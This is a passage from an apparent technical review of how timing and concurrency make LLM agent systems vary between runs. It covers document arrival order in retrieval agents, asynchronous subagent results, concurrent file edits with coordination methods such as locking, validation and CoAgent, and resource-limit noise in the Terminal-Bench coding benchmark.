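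### Deciding after two documents

When agents decided after two documents, the sets they retrieved disagreed by 11.6 to 23.8 percentage points more across orders than within them, depending on the model and task. When they waited for all six, the excess almost disappeared. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna on two of the tasks, in percentage points, show how little the way of reading mattered by comparison:

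| When the agent decides | How it reads the documents | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two | Notes in order of arrival | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| After two | Together, sorted | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| After six | Notes in order of arrival | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| After six | Together, sorted | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Sorting the early documents hardly helped. With DeepSeek on 2Wiki questions that follow a single chain of facts, the excess was 21.6 points with notes and 21.7 with sorting. Sorting ensures that the same two documents always appear in the same order, but the agent still lacks any document that has not arrived. A developer who sorts tool results before adding them to a prompt may therefore remove little of the timing effect if the agent can still act before all the results arrive.

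The sizes of these effects depend on the orders that the researchers chose. The eight orders were a standard order, the five swaps of neighbouring documents that a packet of six allows, a rotation by half the packet, and a reversal. The standard order and four of the swaps begin with the same pair of documents. In the sorted version, the agent's input is therefore identical in 10 of the 28 comparisons between orders, and those ten should add nothing to the excess on average. If so, the 21.7 points for DeepSeek come from the other 18 comparisons, which would average about 34 points. In a real system, the effect could be larger or smaller depending on how much arrival times vary.

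Other studies find that presentation order affects a model's answers even when the model has all its documents. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, gave small Llama and Qwen models the same five retrieved documents in different orders. The answers varied substantially, even when the document with the correct answer always came first. Paruchuri and colleagues found that all 18 of their models sometimes changed their answers when the input order changed. The most stable model, Gemini-Pro 3.1, did so on 13.4% of trials.

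These results conflict less with the small effects in the lower half of the table than they may appear to. Paruchuri and colleagues count an item as changed if any of six orderings gives a different answer, so one differing answer counts as a change even though only 5 of the 15 pairs disagree. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-Pro 3.1's answers changed on 20% of items when the researchers reordered the evidence, but also on 11% when they repeated the same order. The newer models in the timing experiment may also be less sensitive to order than the small models in *Stable-RAG*. Still, the effect of order probably depends on the model and task, so it may not always be as small as it was here.

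### After all the documents have arrived

Document order still affected what agents that had searched early proposed to search for next, even after they received the remaining documents. The researchers gave these agents all six documents and asked what they would do next, but did not carry out the action. The documents that the proposed searches would have retrieved disagreed by 5.5 to 14.7 points more between runs with different orders than between runs with the same order. By then every run had the same six documents, but the runs still differed in their notes and in the results of their first search.

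The lasting effect of document order differed by task. On the single-chain 2Wiki questions, order mainly affected whether DeepSeek chose to search again, with an excess of 14.7 points. When both runs chose to search, the excess in what they would retrieve was only 2.0 points. On MuSiQue, the excess was 3.2 points for the choice to search and 6.2 points for the documents.

Final answers can hide much of this. DeepSeek's answers disagreed as follows on the two kinds of 2Wiki question, where a comparison question involves two separate chains of facts:

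| Task | When the agent decides | Disagreement, same order | Disagreement, different orders | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | After two documents | 32.6% | 35.2% | 2.5 points |
| Comparison | After six | 9.6% | 9.5% | −0.1 |
| Single chain | After two documents | 14.4% | 26.6% | 12.1 |
| Single chain | After six | 25.2% | 26.5% | 1.3 |

On comparison questions, early decisions gave an excess of 21.5 points in the documents retrieved but only 2.5 points in the answers. Different documents can lead to the same answer, and the answers varied a great deal even when the order stayed the same. An auditor checking what evidence an answer rested on would therefore see a timing effect that mostly doesn't show up in the answers alone.

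Removing a timing effect doesn't always make a system more repeatable. On the single-chain questions, waiting reduced the excess from 12.1 points to 1.3, but two runs in different orders still disagreed about 26.5% of the time, because variation within a single order grew by almost as much as the timing effect shrank. A developer who counted only conflicting answers might conclude that waiting had achieved nothing, even though the cause of the conflicts had changed.

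### The case against always waiting

When agents had only one search, waiting to use it usually helped. On comparison questions, DeepSeek searched slightly less often when it waited, but its searches succeeded far more often. The share of runs that found the missing document rose from 13.2% to 79.6%, and accuracy rose from 59.5% to 89.8%. The gains were also large on single-chain questions, but on HotpotQA and MuSiQue the changes in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. These figures are for agents that took notes.

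Waiting worked less well when DeepSeek read all six documents together. On comparison questions, it searched in only one run out of 3,200. It was very stable, but its accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 89.8% for the version that waited and took notes. On HotpotQA, reading six documents together instead of two lowered accuracy from 29.2% to 20.3% and the share of runs with a search from 58% to 8%. An agent that never searches can't retrieve different documents in different runs, so low disagreement is only useful alongside a measure of what the agent found.

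Waiting also takes time, which is one reason to let agents act early. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes agents that continue to reason and launch tool calls while waiting for earlier information. When new information arrives, the agent can revise or cancel a call, and the system also cancels any calls that depended on that call. The system holds back calls that are unsafe to run early, such as those with irreversible effects.

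Another idea is to keep the early decision but require the agent to behave the same way whatever the order of the documents. The researchers prove that this can force an agent to make poor use of documents it already has. Suppose two packets share documents 1 and 2. The other four documents in one packet are about a director, and those in the other are about an actor. Each packet lacks its subject's biography, and one search can find only one of the two biographies. An agent that has read two documents about the director should search for the director's biography.

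Schedule invariance rules this out. Within each packet, director or actor, the agent must choose its search with the same probabilities whichever two documents arrive first. Since documents 1 and 2 could come from either packet, the agent must also use the same probabilities for both packets. If it searches for the director with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q on one packet and q on the other, so it fails half the time averaged over the two packets.

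The general result covers any number of packets and allows some variation:

average regret ≥ max(0, Γ − ρε).

Regret is the loss in usefulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the best action for each packet. Γ is the smallest average loss that any single action can achieve across all the packets, and is ½ in the example. ε is how much the agent's probabilities may change between two sets of early documents that could come from the same packet. ρ is the number of such steps that separate the sets from a common one, and is 1 in the example. If the probabilities may change by 0.2 per step, the smallest possible failure rate drops from 0.5 to 0.3, and the researchers construct a policy that achieves it.

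The bound applies only to decisions made after a fixed number of early arrivals, so it doesn't cover an agent that waits for all six documents. It also describes packets with conflicting needs but doesn't establish how common they are. It is therefore an argument against demanding stability from early decisions, and the evidence against waiting has to come from elsewhere.

In a test that allowed two searches, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 100 single-chain questions, making its first decision after either two or six documents. In both versions, it could search again once all the documents and any results from the first search had arrived. The two-document version was more accurate, at 43.6% against 40.9% (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.4 to 5.1 points), but less stable. Its excess disagreement in the documents retrieved over the whole run was 10.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the six-document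 version.

A second search lets an agent recover from a poor first one, which may explain why the early version did so much better here than with a single search. But the early version also searched more, 1.54 times per run against 1.13, and the two versions found the missing document almost equally often. The test shows that the more repeatable version of an agent can be less accurate, but not whether the early version's gain came from acting early or from the extra searching.

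### Waiting only for the documents a subquestion needs

The researchers' remedy, Confluent Evidence Acquisition (CEA), splits a question into subquestions and assigns each document to one of them before delivery begins. The agent starts on a subquestion once all its documents have arrived, even if documents for other subquestions are missing. It reads each subquestion's documents in a fixed order and keeps separate notes for each subquestion. When comparing two directors, for example, it can start on the first while documents about the second are still on their way. This resembles a Kahn process, which waits for a particular input instead of taking whichever arrives first.

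The subquestions may still compete for a single search. If the system gives it to whichever finishes first, timing again determines what the agent retrieves, even when each subquestion always produces the same query. CEA instead sets priorities in advance. A subquestion can search once its query is ready and every higher-priority subquestion has declined to search, without waiting for lower-priority ones. The results go only to the subquestion that searched, and the final step combines the answers in a fixed order.

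The researchers tested the allocation rule separately by removing a needed document from each side of 100 comparison questions, so that both subquestions called for the search in over 80% of runs. The excess disagreement in the retrieved documents was −0.5 points with fixed priorities. It was 21.1 points when the search went to whichever subquestion finished first, although the queries were about as stable as before. Accuracy was 74.5% and 74.1%, respectively. When only one document was missing, both subquestions called for the search in only about 1% of runs and the rule made almost no difference, so a test limited to these easier cases could miss the fault.

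The researchers prove that, for a fixed plan and a deterministic retriever, the delivery order does not affect the joint distribution of the agent's decisions, retrieved documents and final answer. In the proof, they compare two runs with different delivery orders and give corresponding model calls the same random seed. Each subquestion starts from the same documents in both runs, so it produces the same notes and the same query. Because the priorities are fixed, the agent then chooses the same search, and the results lead to the same answer.

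The proof assumes that the probabilities of a model's responses depend only on the request, not on earlier events in the run. A server without batch invariance can violate this assumption, because a delayed document may change which batch a request is in. Even on a batch-invariant server, the guarantee concerns probabilities, so two runs may still give different answers if the model samples its responses.

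In the tests, CEA did make the order almost irrelevant. On comparison questions with subquestions supplied by the researchers, it reduced the excess disagreement in retrieved documents from 21.5 points to −0.2 for DeepSeek, and from 24.4 to −0.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. A harder test let a model write the plan after seeing only the question and used whatever documents its searches found, without deliberately leaving any out. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna, with 100 questions in each set, were:

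| Question set | Plans with two subquestions | Excess disagreement with CEA | Accuracy, deciding after two documents | Accuracy, waiting for all | Accuracy, CEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 38 | 0.6 points | 38.5% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| HotpotQA | 5 | −0.2 | 38.9% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| MuSiQue | 8 | 1.0 | 26.8% | 25.8% | 26.8% |

The excess was between 7.9 and 19.8 points lower than with early decisions, so leaving out a document does not fully explain the timing effect. But when a plan has only one subquestion, CEA has nothing to start early and waits for all six documents. This happened for at least 92 of the 100 questions in both HotpotQA and MuSiQue, so those results mostly confirm that waiting works and provide little evidence about splitting a question into parts.

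CEA is also only slightly faster than waiting for all the results. When the documents arrived at different times, GPT-5.6 Luna finished its first subquestion an average of 8.7 seconds earlier across the timed tests. The final answer still depended on every subquestion, so total time fell only from 27.3 to 26.5 seconds. Because CEA keeps its notes separate, it used 40% fewer input tokens than a version that carried all the notes through every step, with similar accuracy. For a system with short delays or questions that don't divide neatly, waiting for all the results would be easier to build and nearly as good.

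### Results that arrive while an agent is working

Some agents now routinely keep working while waiting for results. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code runs subagents, which the main agent starts to handle parts of a task, in the background by default. Their results reach the main agent as a notification in a later turn. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent using multiple AI agents*, an earlier Anthropic research system had to wait for all its subagents before moving on. The company wanted to remove that restriction but considered coordination, state management and error handling unsolved problems.

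Some coding agents run their subagents in parallel more than others. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) examined 354 runs of each of three coding agents. Subagents ran in parallel for a median of 52.7% of the run in Claude Code, 23.9% in OpenAI's Codex and 15.6% in Kimi Code.

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents handle results that arrive while they are working. In one example, a subagent reports that its tests pass, and then another subagent cleans up the code. The main agent has to run the tests again, though it gets no message that the first report is out of date. The benchmark has 200 tasks of this general kind. Its software holds each subagent's result until the task reaches a suitable state or a time limit passes, so the main agent normally has relevant work to revise or protect when the result arrives. Because the benchmark controls the schedule,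 it doesn't measure how much natural timing varies.

A score from 0 to 100 gives equal weight to the agent's process and outcome. The process part measures whether the agent made the necessary changes, preserved valid work, avoided forbidden actions and checked the result again. In one run, an agent added a late requirement to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never checked the revised text. It met two of the three applicable process requirements and the full outcome requirement, so it scored 100 × (2/3 + 1)/2, or about 83.

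Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average score of the nine agents, 45.1, and Gemini 3 Flash High had the lowest, 19.2. Reference programs written for each event scored at least 96, so the tasks are achievable. For three of the agents, Zeng and colleagues also scored continuations that the same model had written without seeing the new result. These scored between 3.7 and 16.1, well below the agents' normal scores, which suggests that the agents did use the results, but poorly. Among the events, the lowest averages were 8.6 for duplicate reports and 12.2 for failed subagents, both of which require the agent to leave most of its existing work unchanged. The averages include zeros for runs that the main agent ended before the result arrived, so they don't measure only the quality of its responses.

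Zeng and colleagues also compared asynchronous delivery with batched delivery, in which the main agent received all the results together after every subagent had finished. Average task success was 26.0% with asynchronous delivery and 29.7% with batched delivery. All nine agents did worse with asynchronous delivery, by 1.0 to 6.0 points, and eight used more tokens. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all nine. However, the subagents ran again for each version and could produce different results, whereas the search experiment kept its documents fixed, so the gap can't be attributed to delivery alone with the same confidence.

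Individual runs suggest how acting early can cause errors. In one database-recovery task, two agents opened the database before any subagent had reported and without first decoding its encrypted log. They then filled in records based on assumptions and left one value at 100 when it should have been 150. With batched delivery, both agents decoded the log first and succeeded. Neither version's subagent reports contained the full answer, so the agents did not succeed simply because they received better information.

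When Zeng and colleagues instructed three agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every new result, scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, while model calls rose by 7.5% to 10.2%. They did not report whether the agents followed the instruction, so the gain may have been small because the agents ignored it or because the new plans did not fix their errors.

Better planning also can't help when a subagent's result never arrives. In a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still held one of two required sets of plans. The harness then shut the subagent down, so the final work lacked those plans. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) reports a similar problem in Claude Code's non-interactive mode, where the session ended as soon as the main agent finished its turn. In four test runs, this stopped subagents that were still running. For later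 runs with subagents, the researchers kept the session open while the subagents worked.

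## Agents changing the same files at the same time

The documents in the search experiments stayed the same while agents read them. Coding agents that share a repository also write to it, so one agent can change a file that another has already read.

Yang and colleagues give an example with two agents. Agent A reads `utils.py`, a file of helper functions, and starts writing `main.py`, which calls the helper `f_A`. While A's model is still generating, agent B renames the function to `func_A` and saves `utils.py`. A then saves `main.py`, which now calls a function that doesn't exist. Neither agent made a mistake in its own task. The problem is a stale read, meaning that what A read was correct at the time but out of date when A used it.

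### Twenty possible orders

Suppose each agent takes three steps: it reads the repository, calls its model, and writes the result. Both agents are deterministic, and B also updates every call to the old name that it found while reading. Each agent's own steps stay in order, so the number of ways to interleave them is

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20.

Only two of these 20 orders leave working code. If A finishes before B starts, B finds the call in `main.py` and updates it. If B finishes before A starts, A reads the new name and uses it. In the other 18 orders, each agent reads before the other has written, and `main.py` ends up calling the old name.

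A lost update can happen within a single file. Suppose agent A speeds up one function in `utils.py` while agent B fixes a bug in another function. If both agents read the file before either saves it, and each saves the whole file, the second save erases the first agent's change.

| Order of the steps | Number of orders | What `utils.py` contains at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One agent finishes before the other starts | 2 | Both changes |
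| The agents overlap and B saves last | 9 | Only B's change |
| The agents overlap and A saves last | 9 | Only A's change |

Two deterministic agents with the same instructions can therefore produce three different files. With the rename, however, all 18 bad orders break the code in the same way, so a conflict can make a system fail without making it vary much.

The steps of three agents that each take three steps can occur in 9! / (3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680 orders. The agents work strictly one after another in only six of them. If all three edit the same file, the other 1,674 orders lose at least one agent's change.

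Some orders are much more likely than others, so these counts aren't probabilities. The bad orders are likely because model calls take so long. Suppose A and B each start at a random moment within the same hour. If each takes a minute from read to write, they overlap about 3.3% of the time. If each took 30 milliseconds, as an ordinary program might, they would overlap about once in 60,000 times. A harness that starts its agents together makes overlap almost certain. Yang and colleagues point out that faster inference would reduce conflicts, because it shortens the time between read and write.

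*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* reviews all 1,062 of its runs in which the coding agents Codex, Claude Code or Kimi Code could use parallel subagents, and reports 804 instances of coordination failure. Of these, 213 were uncoordinated writes and 54 involved agents disturbing each other's environment. In one run, two Claude Code subagents used the same temporary directory for their test files. One replaced the directory, and the other kept testing with the wrong files without detecting the change.

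Some of these failures did not change the result. In another run, a Codex subagent replaced a file that the main agent had already built and checked, but the main agent noticed, reconciled the two versions and passed the official test. The study ran few tasks more than once in the same mode, so its results don't show how often the same conflict would recur if a task were run again.

### Is concurrency a separate kind of failure?

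Yang and colleagues argue that many apparent communication failures between agents are concurrency failures, which developers should treat as a distinct failure mode. Developers can recognize one when each agent's actions are correct on their own but the result depends on timing. Ordinary benchmark scores don't separate these failures from others. In the paper's hypothetical example, a system that solves 70% of tasks might be failing another 20% solely because of stale reads, and its developers might respond by looking for a better model. The argument applies only to systems whose agents can change something they share, such as a repository or a message board.

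Yang and colleagues take their main evidence from *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026). In that study, a manager agent divided each task among several engineer agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one version, the engineers shared a workspace and the manager told them to keep to separate files. In the other, called CAID, each engineer had a separate copy of the repository and the manager merged the finished work. Yang and colleagues cite the results for PaperBench, where agents reimplement research papers. Geng and Neubig also tested agents on Commit0-Lite, where they build Python libraries.

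| Setup | PaperBench, 20 papers, two engineers | Commit0-Lite, 16 libraries, four engineers |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Several agents, shared workspace | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Several agents, separate copies | 63.3% | 59.1% |

Agents working in separate copies scored best on both benchmarks. Agents sharing a workspace did worse than a single agent on PaperBench but better than one on Commit0-Lite, where the files and their dependencies were clear from the start and the manager could divide the work more easily.

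These figures all average one score per task, so they show lower average success but don't measure variation between runs. The 7.8-point gap on PaperBench could come from conflicts that spoil the same papers in every run, as the rename nearly always would, or different papers each time. Geng and Neubig's significance tests can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they compare separate copies with a single agent across tasks, not repeated runs.

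Geng and Neubig show two runs of the same task, building a library called minitorch. One passed 8.7% of the tests and the other 34.3%. In both runs the engineers worked on separate copies, so they could not have overwritten each other's files. According to Geng and Neubig, the scores differed because the manager model in the worse run never assigned anyone to `autodiff.py`, a file that many of the tests depend on. Timing may have influenced that decision, since the manager assigns new work as engineers finish, but two runs aren't enough to tell.

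The other results that Yang and colleagues cite are also limited to differences in averages. For example, a bug-fixing system called CodeR solved 22% of issues when a task graph put dependent steps in order, and 10% without the graph. This is good evidence that coordination matters, but Yang and colleagues leave rigorous testing across varied workloads to future work.

### A conflict without overlapping writes

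In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the right experiment by running each test ten times. They paired each of ten office and system-administration tasks with a second task written to conflict with it. When two agents worked on a pair without coordination, only 13% of runs ended in a state that the agents could have reached by working one after the other. The conflicts were deliberate, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary work. The average also doesn't show whether the successes were spread over all ten pairs or came from a few easy ones.

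One of the pairs ran on Kubernetes, software that manages services on a cluster of computers. A faulty update had left three services running the wrong version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy that later receives a little real traffic, for one of the three services, which was called `geo`. The agents acted in this order:

| Time | Action |
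|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services and finds three to repair |
| 4.5 seconds | B reads which version `geo` is running |
| 6.1 seconds | B creates the canary with that version, which is the faulty one |
| 8.2 seconds | A repairs the three services it found |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty version. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had gone first, A would have found the canary and repaired it too. The error arose because each agent read the services before the other had made its changes. Restricting each agent to writing different services would not have helped, because A changed only existing services and B only created a new one.

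An obvious reply to Yang and colleagues is that better models would avoid such failures. Here, a more careful model might have checked the version of the new canary, which A's closing check listed but A decided was outside the task. Lyu and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they say that no stronger model would have acted differently, since every read was accurate when the agent made it. However, the check listed the canary only because B had already created it. If B had been slower, even a more careful model would have had nothing to notice.

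### Locks, late checks and separate copies

Databases have long had ways to prevent these conflicts, and the two main ones are locking and optimistic validation.

With two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and keeps them until it has finished. Other agents can read a file under a shared lock but can't change it. In the rename example, A has read `utils.py`, so B can't save it until A finishes. But B has read `main.py` to look for calls, so A can't save that file until B finishes. Each agent is waiting for the other, which is a deadlock. The system has to pick one of them, undo its work and make it start again.

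Optimistic validation lets both agents work without waiting. When an agent tries to commit its changes, the system checks whether anything the agent read has changed since. If so, the agent has to start again. In the rename example, if B commits first, the system rejects A's `main.py`, and A reads the new name and tries again.

Both methods were designed for transactions that take milliseconds. An agent can hold a lock for minutes while its model generates output, and a failed check at the end can throw away minutes of paid work. Agents also tend to read far more than they need, such as by searching a whole repository, so they take more locks and fail more checks.

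The third approach gives each agent its own copy and merges the copies later. This prevents agents from overwriting each other's unfinished work, but a merge can miss conflicts. Git, the version-control system that Geng and Neubig used, compares lines of text. In the rename example, A changed one file and B another, so Git would merge them without reporting a conflict, and the code would still be broken. Running the tests after the merge could catch the error. Agents usually can't be given their own copies of a live cluster or production database.

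Textual conflicts are common. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) replayed merges of 716 pairs of changes that coding agents had proposed at overlapping times. Git found conflicts in 167 of them, or 23%. The sample deliberately overrepresented pairs from different kinds of agent, so the rate for all agent changes may differ.

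Good delegation can prevent some merge conflicts. On the simpy library, Geng and Neubig's system passed 92.1% of tests with four engineer agents and 44.3% with eight. The manager gave each of the four engineers different files, but in the team of eight it gave several engineers different functions in the same file. This was only one comparison, and the larger team may have had other problems.

### Checking what an agent has read

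Optimistic validation requires a record of what each agent has read. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) gets this record from a server that logs every item it sends to an agent. In one example, four agents are fixing a bug in the web framework Django. Each writes its own document, but they share a description of the database. Two agents read version 3 of the description, which is for PostgreSQL. Another agent then replaces it with version 4, which is for a different database, SQLite. When the first two submit their work, the server's log shows that they read version 3, so the server rejects both submissions and makes the agents read the new version and try again.

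In a test on planning data pipelines, 590 of 639 submissions relied on an outdated view when the check was off, and none of 638 did when it was on. But the server can't detect everything that influences an agent. On another workload, its log covered only 26.1% of the items that agents referred to in a single step, partly because agents can use text from earlier in their context. Keeping the log for a whole session covers more, though Khan still puts the true figure below 70%.

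Preventing stale reads also didn't always improve the work. When each agent had its own document, all 600 runs produced coherent results, whether the agents' information was fresh or stale. When all the agents wrote to one shared document, a judge model found contradictions in every result with the stale-read check on and in 85.6% of results with it off. The check preserved every agent's contribution, including those that contradicted each other, while without it later writes erased many of them.

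The formal model in which Khan treats every model call as deterministic includes four concurrency faults, each with a different remedy:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent writes something based on a value that has since changed | Locks, or a check before committing |
| Causal cascade | An agent builds on another agent's result, which that agent later withdraws | Track which results depend on which, and undo them together |
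| Tool-effect reordering | Actions take effect in a different order from the one requested | Commit the actions in the requested order |
| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool that is gone by the time it acts | Work from a saved copy of the tool list |

Khan arranges the remedies in levels, each preventing one more fault than the level below, and proves this with a program verifier. Khan also reproduced a lost update in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow and found reordered tool effects in the agent framework LangGraph. In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the task. Khan designed the 1% and 100% tasks to produce extreme rates, so the range shows how much the task matters but doesn't give a typical rate.

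### Repairing only what changed

CoAgent avoids both waiting and starting over. It ranks the agents and starts them all at once, and the final result should be the one they would have reached by working one at a time in that order. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the lower-ranked agent, whose model decides whether the change matters and corrects only the affected work. If two writes happen in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them with an undo action that each tool supplies in advance, then reapplies them in the right order. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, must wait until all higher-ranked agents have finished.

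In the Kubernetes example, agent A ranked above agent B. When A repaired `geo`, CoAgent notified B, which changed the canary's version and kept the rest of its work unchanged. The table gives average speeds for all ten pairs and the time taken in this example.

| Method | Average speed, compared with one agent at a time | Kubernetes example |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 50.2 seconds, correct |
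| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 seconds, wrong |
| Locking | 1.04 | 53.1 seconds, correct |
| Optimistic validation | 0.93 | 63.7 seconds, correct |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 seconds, correct |

Locking caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run, which used up nearly all the time saved by working in parallel. Optimistic validation forced 0.95 restarts per run and used 1.83 times as many tokens as running one agent at a time, compared with 1.15 times as many for CoAgent. CoAgent's main weakness is that it depends on the model's judgement. In five of 100 runs, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered.

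In Khan's tests, by contrast, an optimistic method used about 8% more tokens on one workload and showed no clear increase on the others, while locking used up to 2.3 times as many. The results probably differ because Lyu and colleagues designed every pair of tasks to conflict. Optimistic validation uses more tokens when agents conflict more often, so neither set of results applies generally.

### Correct results that still differ

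Locking and optimistic validation guarantee serializability if they cover everything the agents read and write, but the result may match a different serial order from one run to the next.

Lyu and colleagues have an example in which the order matters. One agent sets x to half of y, and the other sets y to half of x. If both values start at 8, there are three possible results:

| What happens | x | y | Serializable? |
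|---|---|---|---|
| The first agent finishes before the second starts | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| The second agent finishes before the first starts | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Both agents read before either writes | 4 | 4 | No |

If each agent reads, calls its model and then writes, 18 of the 20 possible orders of these steps give the last result, x = 4 and y = 4. Two agents that start together without coordination will therefore almost always produce it. Locks rule out this result, but the system may then produce either of the other two, so in this case making the system correct also makes it less repeatable.

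Timing often decides which serial order the system follows. *Complete CALM* (2026) explains that under two-phase locking, B comes after A once B has to wait for a lock that A holds. If the agents deadlock, the order depends on which one the system restarts. Under optimistic validation, the first agent to commit goes first. Geng and Neubig's manager merges each engineer's work as soon as it is ready, and an engineer whose work conflicts with the main copy has to resolve the conflict. The engineers' relative speed can therefore determine which of them makes the extra model calls.

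The same thing happens when agents compete for a place or an object in a simulated world. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) notes that accepting requests in order of arrival can change which agent succeeds, even if every agent's intention stays the same. Rejecting all conflicting requests removes the effect of order, but it may stop the agents from getting anything done.

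A test of correctness can easily miss this variation. Lyu and colleagues counted a run as correct if it matched either serial order, which is the right test for serializability, but a system could pass it every time and still produce different results from run to run. This wouldn't matter in the Kubernetes example, where both orders lead to the same final state, but it would in the example with x and y.

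### Deciding the order in advance

Deterministic databases set the order of transactions before executing them. In Calvin, one of the first such systems, a central sequencer orders each batch of transactions, as *STAR* (2018) describes. The transactions acquire their locks in that order, according to *Highly Available Queue-oriented Speculative Transaction Processing* (2021). Transactions that don't conflict can still run in parallel, and the order of those that do conflict doesn't depend on which one reaches a record first.

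*ForeSight* (2025), which describes another deterministic database, proves determinism and serializability separately because a system can have either property without the other. If a harness always made both agents read before either wrote, the example with x and y would give 4 and 4 every time, which is deterministic but not serializable.

Deterministic databases are mainly meant to keep copies of the same data identical. In Calvin, a sequencer gives every copy the same order of requests, so the copies agree. But the sequencer may produce a different order in another run if the requests reach it in a different order. To make two runs agree, a developer has to save the order from the first run or base it on something that doesn't depend on timing, such as each agent's position in a list.

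Calvin's method is also hard to apply directly to agents. To hand out locks in a fixed order, the database needs a list of the records each transaction will use, but a coding agent often finds out which files it needs only as it works. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) suggests that agents declare what their tasks will touch, or that the harness infer it, so that the harness can detect conflicts before the effects spread. CoAgent borrows Calvin's idea of choosing the order in advance but ranks whole agents, so it doesn't need a complete list of files at the start. If the first agent in the example with x and y always ranks higher, the intended result is always x = 4 and y = 2.

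Timing can still affect what CoAgent's agents do. B may read the repaired version of `geo` directly in one run, but in another read the faulty version and receive a notification later. The serial order is the same in both runs, but B's model receives different text, as the search agents did when documents arrived in a different order. CoAgent's proof depends on B behaving as if it had read the correct value from the start, and the five misjudged notifications show that agents don't always do this.

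A harness can prevent timing from affecting the agents' prompts by giving each agent a copy of the same starting version, waiting for all of them to finish, and merging their work in a fixed order. If the models and tools are also deterministic, the result will be the same every time. It may still be wrong. For example, the rename would break `main.py` in every run, but a developer could reproduce the failure and find its cause.

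## Errors, time limits and memory limits in a coding benchmark

A harness that waits for every agent to finish usually sets a time limit in case one never does. Most harnesses also limit the memory that an agent's programs can use. Whether a run reaches either limit can depend on how busy the machine or the network is. Some of the best evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work at the command line. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0 as 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution, and tests that check the result. The benchmark scores one agent program at a time, but multi-agent systems depend on the same kinds of limits and retries.

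### A guaranteed amount and a ceiling

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments where the agents work, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, February 2026) attributes the discrepancy to how the cluster enforced each task's resource specification.

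Container systems have separate settings for the amount of memory they reserve for a container in advance and the limit at which they kill it. Anthropic's cluster set both to the task's specification. If a task specified 2 GB, the cluster would kill a container that briefly needed 2.1 GB, even on a machine with plenty of free memory. The company that hosted the official leaderboard runs let containers exceed the specification temporarily.

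The reservation and the ceiling can easily end up equal by accident. Anthropic's cluster ran on Kubernetes, and according to Red Hat's *Manage resources for pods and containers*, Kubernetes copies the ceiling into the reservation if no reservation is specified. Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, has policies that set only a reservation, only a ceiling, both, or neither, according to its *Managing Resources*. Two teams can therefore start from the same task file and apply different limits.

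### What extra headroom changed

Anthropic ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks in six configurations, from strict enforcement of the specification (1x) to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell with each step toward no limit.

| Configuration | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x: killed on exceeding the specification | 5.8% | – |
| 3x: killed on exceeding three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within chance variation |
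| No ceiling | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

From 1x to 3x, infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 points and successes rose by about 2, so ordinary failures rose by nearly 2 if every attempt ends in one of these three outcomes. Many attempts that would have crashed at 1x instead ran to the end and failed. Anthropic also found that most of the tasks that crashed at 1x would have failed regardless. The small rise in successes could be chance (p = 0.40) or a real gain that the experiment was too small to confirm.

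When the limit was raised from 3x to none at all, errors fell by 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4. The drop in errors can explain at most 1.6 points of that rise, so over 2 points must have come from attempts that would otherwise have failed without an error. Up to about 3x, extra headroom mostly stops the system from killing containers over brief spikes. Beyond that, it lets agents succeed with methods that a tighter limit would rule out.

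The task `bn-fit-modify` requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some language models begin by installing a standard set of Python data-science libraries. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions, which needs far less memory. A generous memory limit allows both approaches, but a tight one favours the second, because the container runs out of memory while installing the libraries, before the agent has written any of its solution.

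Memory mattered less on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in existing software. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, and the score was only 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a memory reservation and a higher limit for each task, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance.

### Which failures would happen again?

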